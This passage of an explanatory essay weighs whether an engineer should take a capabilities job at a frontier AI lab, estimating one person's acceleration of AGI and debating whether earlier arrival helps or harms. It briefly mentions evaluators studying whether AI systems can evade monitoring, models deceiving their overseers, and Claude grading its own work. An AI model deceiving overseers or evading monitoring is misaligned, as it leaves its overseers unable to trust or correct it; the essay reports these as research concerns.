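# Deciding whether to take a capabilities role at an AI lab when its effects are hard to forecast

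## What is a capabilities role, and what decision does it pose?

A capabilities role is a job doing capabilities work, which is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The best-known of these jobs are at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell chatbots and coding tools, but *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2023), describes all the leading ones as aiming directly at highly powerful, general artificial intelligence. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but here it means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

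Well-informed people disagree about whether AGI should arrive soon, or at all. Those who fear it think that its makers may be unable to control it, or that somebody will use it to do enormous harm. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, shares these fears. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked lab employees to consider whether they want to join an effort that may be pushing humanity "towards the brink". Those who want AGI soon expect faster progress in medicine and science and a richer world, and some add that a careful company or country should get there before a careless one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds in an essay that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes that essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An engineer with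 a job offer from a lab has to decide while this disagreement is unresolved.

### How a lab makes a model

Current AI models are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers (the weights) arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. Engineers feed a model examples, measure its mistakes, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes, rather than writing its skills by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the whole process into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and two of these stages are training.

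Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict an immense quantity of text, and often images and audio too. For text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is a poor assistant because it only continues whatever text it receives.

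Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's skills and behaviour. Engineers may train the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical scans. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score sometimes comes from human opinion, and for mathematics or code it can come from an automatic check on whether the answer is right.

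Pretraining researchers look for designs and methods that get a better base model out of the same number of chips. Reinforcement learning researchers build the tasks that models train on and the scoring for them. Data teams collect, clean and filter the training material, and increasingly they generate it artificially. Infrastructure engineers keep training runs going. In its advert for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, Anthropic wants someone to trace faults ranging from broken hardware to odd behaviour in training, shorten each training step, and respond on evenings and weekends during a launch. Chip designers, at the labs or at suppliers such as Nvidia, make all of this work cheaper. 80,000 Hours also counts non-technical jobs in sales, fundraising and recruitment among those whose main effect is to help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer.

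The most important of these jobs has changed more than once. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that scaling up models contributed most to progress and that post-training contributed less. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described nearly the opposite, with recent gains coming increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 partly support the report's account, though only for that one lab. They track log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training.

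Then pretraining progress sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to one company's score on a small sample of its own code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the data are so limited. Still, somebody who receives a pretraining offer at the end of 2026 should assume that the job is close to the centre of what drives progress in the field, which was less clear two years earlier.

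### Work that does both

Safety work is work whose main aim is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Examples include testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and protecting their weights from theft. Because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, a single piece of work can be both.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clear example. People mark which of a model's answers to the same request they prefer, and those preferences are used to score its answers in training, so that it learns to give the kind people like. Most researchers regard this as a safety technique, because it gets models to do what people want and to turn down harmful requests. It also turned base models into something the public would pay for. 80,000 Hours says the technique has made models easier to control but has also arguably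 sped up the whole field.

The labs do not keep capabilities and safety work apart in their own training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a July advertisement for a post-training engineer, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the purpose of post-training is to improve the models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety" (alignment is, roughly, getting a model to pursue what its makers intend). An engineer in that role could work on coding ability one month and honesty the next.

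One of the 11 experts who replied to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* survey called the distinction so fuzzy that people often shouldn't use it to guide what they do. The same expert noted that a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it tempts a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Another respondent suggested a more usable test, which is whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI, especially by making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. A better training algorithm does that. Teaching an existing base model to follow instructions makes it more useful but adds little to its understanding, so it is much less worrying by this test.

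That is a better question than "is this capabilities or safety?", but it needs updating. The respondent wrote before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had shown how much new ability reinforcement learning can add. Because reinforcement learning is part of post-training, "it's only post-training" is now a weak excuse, though it was a decent one in 2023.

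### Who has to choose, and between what

A new graduate, an experienced engineer and a current employee face different versions of the decision. The graduate contributes little at first but can learn a lot, so the job's effect on the rest of their career may matter more than the work they do in it. The experienced engineer contributes much sooner, but would also contribute elsewhere. The current employee already has the job and keeps it by default. Some employees leave. Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to his posted account, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. Others stay and try to change the company. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they should organise and bargain together.

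The alternatives are wider than "the lab or nothing". A candidate can ask the same lab for a role in safety, security or policy. Outside the labs, 80,000 Hours lists:

- government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- non-profit research groups, think tanks and university departments
- companies that build products with AI but do not push the frontier

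Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wants lab researchers to join efforts like it. There is also a case for pressuring the companies from outside. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* calls for more investigative journalists and advocates, and for louder objections from staff. These options don't all suit the same people, since an engineer who is very good at keeping ten thousand chips running may be a mediocre journalist.

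Ruth, an invented candidate, is 33 and has spent eight years running large computing clusters for a cloud company. A frontier lab in San Francisco has offered her a job on its pretraining team, with much the same duties as in Anthropic's London advert. She also has an offer from a non-profit across the bay in Berkeley that tests other people's models and reports what it finds. Its work resembles that of METR, a real evaluator. METR says on its *Careers* page that it measures what AI systems can do on their own, studies whether they can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments.

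Money matters less to this choice than one might guess. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advert for pretraining in San Francisco lists pay of $350,000 to $850,000 a year, and a similar copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advert lists $286,000 to $503,000. The ranges overlap, although a lab can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot. Ruth could live very well on either salary. She would be good at both jobs, she thinks AGI will probably arrive during her working life, and she wants it to go well, but she doesn't know whether her work at the lab would help.

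### From one job to the arrival of AGI

For Ruth's work at the lab to affect how AGI turns out, it has to pass through a chain of causes:

1. Her work changes the lab's progress. If she shortens each training step by 2%, the lab can finish its run sooner or train a slightly better model on the same chips.
2. The lab's progress changes the field's progress. Rivals may pick up its ideas from papers or leaks, or hurry in order to keep up. But labs also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so one lab's gain may partly be another's loss.
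3. The field's progress changes when AGI arrives and how: who builds it, how suddenly it comes, and how much practice people have had with systems just short of it.
4. The timing and manner of its arrival change how well things go for everyone.

Ruth would also talk to colleagues, learn things, earn money and perhaps one day run a team, and some of that could matter more than the training steps. The chain is only the most direct route from the job to AGI, and the one people usually have in mind when they call such work dangerous or valuable.

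The quantity that matters at every link is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if a person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. It is easy to misjudge this by looking only at what the person did. Suppose Ruth finds a fault that would have delayed the lab by a week. She saved a week if nobody else would have found it, but a day at most if a colleague would have found it the next morning. The same reasoning applies to the job as a whole. If Ruth declines it, the lab will eventually hire someone else, and she will join the evaluator, which will then turn away the next candidate on its list. The comparison is therefore between a world where Ruth works at the lab and one where she works at the evaluator and other people's jobs have changed too.

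A counterfactual effect has a size and a sign. The size is how much difference the choice makes, and the sign is whether that difference is good or bad on balance. A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let *d* be the number of days by which Ruth's taking the lab job brings AGI forward, and let *v* be the value to the world of each day of earlier arrival, negative if earlier is worse. If only the date mattered, then

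effect of taking the job = *d* × *v*

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is two days. Ruth then does two days' worth of good or harm, depending on whether *v* is positive or negative. Measuring *d* more precisely would not tell her which. If one friend says that a single engineer hardly matters and another says that AGI is coming too fast, they could both be right, because the first claim is about *d* and the second is about *v*.

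The formula leaves out who builds AGI and how suddenly it arrives, and a day gained by a careful lab may not be worth the same as a day gained by a reckless one. *d* could also be negative, since 80,000 Hours thinks that some roles aimed at reducing risk could slow progress down. For a pretraining job, *d* is almost certainly positive, because the lab would be paying Ruth to make training faster and more reliable.

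## How much can one person bring AGI forward?

Acceleration is how much sooner AGI arrives because of a piece of work. Nobody can measure it directly for one person, because that would require comparing the same year with and without Ruth at the lab. But we can estimate it roughly by taking the progress the whole field makes in a year and working out how much of it she adds.

### A formula for the days gained

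At its current pace, the field moves one year closer to AGI every year. Let *s* be the share of that progress that comes from research labour, meaning people's research and engineering. The rest comes mainly from more and better chips.

More labour speeds up research, but usually less than proportionally, because researchers duplicate each other's work, queue for the same chips and use up the easiest ideas first. λ (lambda) describes these diminishing returns. With 1% more labour, research goes 1% faster if λ is 1, but only 0.5% faster if λ is 0.5.

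The other terms describe Ruth's own contribution. If *N* people do this kind of research, the average one supplies 1/*N* of the labour. Ruth's productivity relative to that average is *q*, so a *q* of 2 means that she gets twice as much done. The share of her work that nobody else would have done is *r*. Her job therefore raises the field's research labour by *r* × *q* / *N*. Multiplying by λ gives the gain in research progress, and multiplying by *s* gives the gain in total progress. Over a year:

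days of acceleration = 365 × *s* × λ × *r* × *q* / *N*

As in the previous section, *d* is how much one person brings AGI forward, here by spending one year in the job. The two sets of values below are illustrative guesses, one modest and one generous.

| Term | Meaning | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | share of progress that comes from research labour | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| λ | return to adding researchers | 0.5 | 1 |
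| *r* | share of the work nobody else would have done | 0.3 | 1 |
| *q* | productivity relative to the average | 1 | 30 |
| *N* | number of such researchers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Result | acceleration from one year's work | about 8 minutes | about 9 days |

The high result is about 1,600 times the low one. *q* and *N* together account for a factor of 150, while *s* accounts for only 1.6. A candidate can therefore improve her estimate most by thinking carefully about how good she is and how many people do comparable work.

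The formula treats the whole field as one pool of researchers, so it can overstate or understate Ruth's effect. If labs kept their secrets perfectly, only the leading lab's progress would set the date of AGI. Ruth's work would then have no effect on that date if she joined a lab that was going to come second, and more effect than the formula implies if she joined the leader, because *N* would be that lab's staff alone. Real labs are somewhere between perfect secrecy and a single shared pool. Anthropic, at least, thinks it knows things that its rivals don't. When it cut evidence from an outside assessment of its research speed, its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

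The estimate also leaves out rare breakthroughs. Expert 11, a respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, imagined a stroke of genius that brings AGI six months closer. If one researcher in 10,000 had such an idea in a given year, researchers would each bring AGI forward by about 26 minutes on average from such ideas alone, over three times the low case. Expert 11 also pointed out that someone with such an idea could choose not to tell their employer.

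Computing power also limits how much one person can add. Most ideas in this field need a large experiment to show whether they work, and hiring another researcher doesn't give the lab more chips. If a lab already has more ideas than it can test, another clever person adds very little, and λ could be close to zero.

### Would somebody else do the work?

People who defend capabilities jobs often say that a lab has plenty of applicants, so if one person turned the job down, someone else would do the same work. This is a claim about replaceability, and in the formula it means that *r* is close to zero.

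80,000 Hours helped to popularise this argument and, in its early days, also used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented too simple a version. According to the article, the argument shows that a person's counterfactual effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and a large harm is still large if it is halved.

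In its advice on frontier labs, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to think that *r* is well above zero. First, a lab that offers Ruth the job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and although labs make hiring mistakes, the offer is still evidence that she would. Second, the labs pay very well and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talented people and that hiring one more would increase the total work done.

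It helps to separate how many jobs Ruth's decision creates from how good her replacement would be. Let *j* be the number of extra jobs that exist in the field because she joined it, and suppose that the candidate she displaces would have done 80% as much work. Then

*r* = 1 − (1 − *j*) × 0.8

If the number of jobs is fixed, *j* is 0 and *r* is 0.2, which is the difference between her and the runner-up. If the field ends up with one more job, *j* is 1 and *r* is 1.

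Economists have a standard way to think about *j*, which 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* sets out. When one more person is willing to do a certain job, pay in that line of work falls by a minute amount. Employers respond by creating slightly more jobs, and some workers respond by going elsewhere. If *D* measures how strongly employers respond to a change in pay and *S* how strongly workers do, then

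*j* = *D* / (*D* + *S*)

When labor supply and demand respond equally to wages, one extra applicant adds half a job on average. Most extra applicants don't change the number of jobs, but if 1,000 of them would together create 500 jobs, the average is half a job each.

The number of jobs that one more applicant adds varies a lot between occupations. Medical schools have a fixed number of places, so another applicant adds almost none. The article's guess is less than half a job in banking, where people can easily move to other work, and between a half and one in charities, where people want to stay. For highly specialised posts the figure may be close to one, because some employers use threshold hiring, which means they take everybody who clears a certain bar and leave the post empty if nobody does. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same supply-and-demand model and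 concludes that replaceability fails even at firms that don't hire this way.

A pretraining team that can't find enough people who understand very large clusters looks like threshold hiring. A team with a fixed headcount, or with no spare chips for a new hire, is more like a medical school. Ruth can find out which situation applies by asking the lab what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours recommended in 2015. If the job has been open for eight months, *r* is probably high.

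The runner-up's next job also matters. If Ruth beats someone who then joins a rival lab, the field has gained nearly a whole researcher, even though her own lab has only filled one post. Ruth's alternative matters too. She would otherwise join the evaluator, so her decision determines whether capabilities research gains her labour. An engineer choosing between two frontier labs would do much the same work at either, so *r* for the field as a whole would be near zero. For Ruth, 0.6 seems a better guess than the low case's 0.3. The formula gives 0.6 if she adds half a job.

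Some people reject the calculation on moral grounds. Shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman would have shot them a moment later, and 80,000 Hours notes that most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results would agree. On that view, a person who believes the work is harmful can't excuse doing it by saying that someone else would take the job, however small *r* is.

### Average researchers and exceptional ones

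The best-known numerical estimate of one person's effect comes from Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey, who called the line between capabilities and safety fuzzy. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so Expert 8 estimated that one more researcher would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. Expert 8 thought the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field were probably much larger than that.

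If *N* is 6,000 and every other term is 1, the formula gives a six-thousandth of a year, or about 88 minutes. This estimate ignores diminishing returns, replaceability and the contribution of chips, all of which would make it smaller. But 6,000 is a poor count of Ruth's future colleagues. Another respondent, Expert 6, doesn't regard most academic machine learning as work on the bottlenecks to AGI. If a tenth of the 6,000 authors worked on the bottlenecks, the same calculation would give almost 15 hours.

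80,000 Hours thinks Expert 8's argument has some merit but is wary of it because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts. Expert 8 excluded labs and large funders from the argument, which are big enough to change the field's direction on their own.

Expert 9 disagrees about *q*. This respondent sees AI as a small field with "an extreme concentration of talent", where the best researchers and engineers make much of the progress by themselves. Very talented people should therefore be especially careful about what they work on.

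These two positions are more compatible than they look, because *q* must average 1 across all researchers. Imagine a field of 1,000 in which 20 people have a *q* of 30. Those 20 do 600 of the field's 1,000 units of work, and the other 980 do the remaining 400, or about 0.4 each. So if Expert 9 is right, most researchers contribute even less than Expert 8's argument implies, and a handful contribute far more. Expert 10's claim that the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher is "usually small" allows for those exceptions.

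A new hire doesn't know which group she will belong to. In the imagined field she has a 2% chance of being one of the 20 people with a *q* of 30, and that chance accounts for 0.6 of her expected *q* of 1. Neither expert offers data on how unequal researchers' output is, so 30 is only a guess at what an exceptional person might achieve. Pay is weak evidence, but the top salary in the San Francisco pretraining advert is only about 2.4 times the bottom one, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect thirtyfold differences among the people it hires through adverts. Ruth's eight years of experience suggest that she will be good at the job, but they aren't much evidence that she will be one of the 20, so a *q* of about 1 is a sensible starting point.

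### How much progress depends on people

The values of *s* and λ are hard to estimate because labour and computing power have grown together for years. In the past year, AI tools made researchers more productive. This is closer to an experiment because it resembles a sudden increase in research labour, and one outside organisation was able to examine the results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and on data about training, computing power and unreleased models that the evaluators saw between August and October. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities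 Index, which combines many test results into one score, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it stresses how uncertain that number is. This is also the most recent evidence on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same chips. If compute growth didn't speed up, most of the extra pace must have come from better methods and data, which makes it hard to believe that research labour matters little.

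One can go a little further by comparing the two cases with what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If labour becomes *M* times as effective and everything else stays the same, the new pace relative to the old one is

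(1 − *s*) + *s* × *M*^λ

If the staff are right that *M* is 12, the pace would be 2.2 times the old one in the low case and 9.8 times in the high case. METR's central figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, so the low values of *s* and λ would fit much better. But if AI has only doubled the staff's useful output, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one in the low case and 1.8 times in the high case, and the high values would fit better.

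METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't necessarily make a faster company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, objecting to its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A twelvefold gain is probably a large exaggeration, so we can't tell from this comparison which case is closer.

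The index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to mean that strong diminishing returns have not yet appeared. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

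If *s*, λ and *N* lie anywhere between the values in the table, and Ruth's *r* is 0.6 and her *q* is 1, a year of her work would bring AGI forward by between 16 minutes and about 4 hours. There is a small chance that she is exceptional and would bring it forward by several days. Whether that does any harm depends on *v*, the value of each day of earlier arrival.

### Which jobs add the most

An average hides large differences between jobs. In 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked scaling above post-training because it expected scale, better data and better algorithms to contribute more to the next generation of models. Since then, post-training has driven much of the progress, and pretraining has picked up again. METR's finding counts against the simplest version of the 2024 view, that more chips produce nearly all the progress, because the pace roughly doubled without any faster growth in compute. But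 steady growth in compute may still account for a good part of the underlying pace, and people are still needed to make the chips work together.

The same finding may overstate how much reinforcement learning contributes to AGI, because the method works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and those are the tasks that Anthropic's index covers. AGI may also depend on judgement in situations where nobody can mark the answer right or wrong. Even so, the evidence no longer supports ranking pretraining clearly above reinforcement learning for a person of given ability. Adapting an existing model for a particular customer ranks well below both, although successful products help fund the next round of training.

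An infrastructure engineer's effect is sometimes easier to estimate directly. The 2% that Ruth might cut from each training step would save almost two days on a three-month run. If a colleague would have found the same improvement a month into the run, Ruth saved only 2% of a month, or about 14 hours. That is time saved for one lab on one run, and it brings AGI forward only if that lab is in front or its rivals benefit too. This would be a good result for a year's work, so it is consistent with a typical effect of minutes or hours.

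Work on AI research assistants may now have an unusually large effect. If most of the recent acceleration comes from AI, an engineer who makes the lab's internal coding agents 5% more useful helps every researcher who relies on them. The formula has no term for this, but a high *q* could represent it, though its value would depend more on the job than on the person's talent.

Some non-technical jobs also have more effect than you might expect from their titles. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey singled out fundraising for a lab and publicity that creates excitement about its models, especially in senior roles. Someone who raises an extra billion dollars enables the lab to buy chips and pay researchers, and their effect depends little on how many researchers already exist. Expert 6 adds that impressive capabilities work can speed up progress indirectly by leading other companies to spend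 more.

At the low end, Expert 6 tells students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects never matter much. Expert 6 also expects work to have a smaller lasting effect if other people are already doing it, or if it suits only today's hardware and models. Part of Ruth's job fits this description. A fix for one generation of chips may be useless two years later, though it will still have helped to finish a training run.

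### When AI does more of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and development its Claude models carry out. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 0 AI plays no part. At level 3 it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human involved.

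By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The company's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 AI agents at any one time. These are programs that carry out long tasks semi-independently.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic arrived at the figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A list of old tasks could miss new kinds of work that people had moved on to, but TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a comparison with a set of tasks from January found no increase in entirely new work done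 by humans.

A bigger problem is that Claude is marking its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI and the lack of a standard method. The percentage also doesn't measure how much the work matters, and a quarter of all tasks could contain much less than a quarter of the value. METR's later assessment suggests this is the case. It found that researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish's summary is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

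How far AI will automate AI research remains in dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research is. Some saw AI as just another software tool. The later evidence makes the most sceptical views harder to defend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to test.

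AI raises Ruth's *q* only if she gets more out of it than other researchers do, because *q* is relative to them. If AI makes everybody three times as productive, her share of the year's progress stays the same, and so does the number of days by which she brings AGI forward.

*N* could rise or fall. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If only 100 people did all the research that mattered, and the other low-case values stayed the same, each of them would bring AGI forward by about six and a half hours a year instead of 8 minutes. But if AI agents counted as contributors themselves and supplied nine-tenths of the research labour, each person's effect would fall to about 40 minutes. Which estimate is right depends on what the agents would do without their supervisors. If they would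 sit idle, much of the credit for their work belongs to the people directing them, but if a colleague could take over Ruth's agents the next morning, she deserves very little of it.

The people who gain most influence will probably be those who do what AI can't yet do. A process can only go as fast as its slowest necessary part allows, which engineers call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, that part is already human code review. Commenters made a related point about a model by Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer AI's speed-up from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. If coding takes half of someone's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding can only double their output. Choosing which large experiments get the chips may also be a slow part, and a few senior people make most of those choices.

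AI also changes *r*, and for Ruth this may matter most. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report, divides model development into research and engineering. The engineering includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs, which is Ruth's job. If an agent could find in an hour the fault that a colleague would have found the next morning, then AI would do part of her work if she turned down the job, and the lab wouldn't need another candidate to accept it for that part. Her effect on the date of AGI could therefore shrink even as she gets more done.

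How much of a head start lasts depends on why research is speeding up. Suppose that Ruth gains the field one day of progress at today's pace, and that the pace has doubled by the time AGI is close. If it doubled because new chips arrived on a fixed schedule, her work brings AGI forward by only half a day. If it doubled because better AI did the research, reaching each stage a day earlier also starts the next stage a day earlier, so AGI arrives a full day earlier. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration suggests that most of an early gain would last, at least at Anthropic.

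## Is bringing AGI forward good or bad?

If Ruth's work brings AGI forward by a few hours, whether that helps or harms depends on whether *v*, the value of AGI arriving a day earlier, is positive or negative. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey named six effects of taking a capabilities job, thought the good and bad ones were similar in size, and advised against being confident in any answer.

| Effect | Expert 4's verdict | Depends on when AGI arrives? |
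|---|---|---|
| More safety-minded people gain skills that they may later use to reduce the risk | good | no |
| Less time to work on alignment and governance | bad | yes |
| Fewer developers building AGI in the decisive period | good | yes |
| More safety-minded people inside the companies, building support for safety | good | no |
| Less time for such people to reach influential posts | bad | yes |
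| Less time for geopolitics to change | unclear | yes |

Four of the six effects depend on timing. Of those four, two are bad, one is good, and one could be either. Counting them doesn't show whether bringing AGI forward is good or bad overall, because one large effect could outweigh the rest. The list also leaves out the most obvious benefit of an early AGI, the lives it might save.

### Less time to prepare

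Nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI system much more capable than people would do what its makers intend. If AGI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to find out, and governments have less time to write laws and set up agencies that can enforce them.

People who favour speed often reply that serious safety research has to wait for powerful systems anyway. Expert 3 accepts that AGI would make some of this research much easier, but thinks that hurrying still wastes scarce serial time. Some problems need this time because their steps have to follow one another, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't halve the wait. Expert 3 imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that somebody destroys 5 years after AGI arrives.

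If progress on the problem is steady, researchers solve 5% of it in each year before AGI and 10% in each year after. They solve half the problem in the five years after AGI, so they need ten years before it to solve the other half. If AGI is ten years away and they start today, they finish just in time. If it arrives in nine years, they have solved 95% when time runs out, and if it arrives in three, only 65%.

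This example depends on the five years starting when AGI arrives. Expert 3's assumption is the more natural one, because the danger Expert 3 has in mind is that somebody launches an AGI they can't control, which nobody can do until AGI exists. If the world instead had 15 years left regardless of when AGI arrived, an earlier AGI would help by speeding up research sooner. With AGI in nine years instead of ten, researchers would finish half a year earlier.

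The best objection is that safety research may need far less than ten years, because AGI could do much of it quickly. If AGI cut the remaining work to one year, the five-year window would be enough without a head start. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, writes that he and his colleagues don't think anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. Researchers would also have to rely on a system's safety work before they knew whether the system was safe.

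The need to adapt laws and institutions is a stronger reason to want more time, because AI can't speed that up in the same way. It can draft a bill in a minute, but legislators still have to agree on it, and a regulator still has to hire and train inspectors. But governments tend to respond to dangers they can see, so a year with systems close to AGI may produce more preparation than several years without them.

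### Three arguments for getting there sooner

An overhang is unused computing power or money that could produce a sudden jump in capability once progress resumes. Suppose labs stop training for two years while the stock of chips grows fourfold each year. The first training run after the stop could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. People would then face a much stronger system without having learned from the ones in between. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among many ways a pause could backfire.

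Expert 6 makes a similar argument about money. If labs spend more on large models now, spending has less room to jump around the time of AGI. The world would then have more time with systems just short of AGI, which would draw attention to alignment and make it easier to study by experiment. But Expert 6 points out that extra spending usually pays for work that brings AGI closer, and that a lot of safety research doesn't need the most capable models.

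The overhang argument doesn't apply well to Ruth's job. Making a training step 2% faster lets each chip do more training, but it doesn't use up spare chips or money. Somebody who raises funds for a lab could more plausibly claim to be reducing an overhang. And if Ruth turns the offer down, training will continue, so she can't cause the sudden restart that makes a pause risky.

Another argument is that the longer AGI takes, the more companies and governments will be able to build it, because chips and methods improve. Expert 11 thinks the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five labs can deal with one another in good faith and agree on ways to stop many smaller labs from doing something rash. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of launching a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

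But the few developers who reach AGI early have also had less time to prepare. If the rush raised each one's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 15%, three developers would be almost as dangerous as ten careful ones. The field also currently has several close competitors rather than one careful leader. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

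The third argument is that more capable models are more useful subjects for safety research. Some proposed methods use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and researchers can't test these methods properly on a model too weak to help. They also can't observe how a model deceives its overseers until it is capable of deception.

The need for more capable models to study was a good reason for speed in 2023, but it is a much weaker one now. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei didn't think slowing down made much sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him now calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If researchers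 still have more to learn from current models, extra time with them may be more useful than getting the next ones sooner.

### What a year's delay costs in lives

The medical argument for speed hasn't weakened in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Every delay would mean that some people die of diseases that faster progress would have cured in time.

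About 170,000 people die each day, or a little over 60 million a year, out of roughly 8 billion. That is about 0.75% of everyone alive. If AGI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. The delay also saves lives if it makes AGI less likely to kill everyone. Cutting that risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, because 1% of 8 billion is 80 million. The break-even point is therefore

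60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

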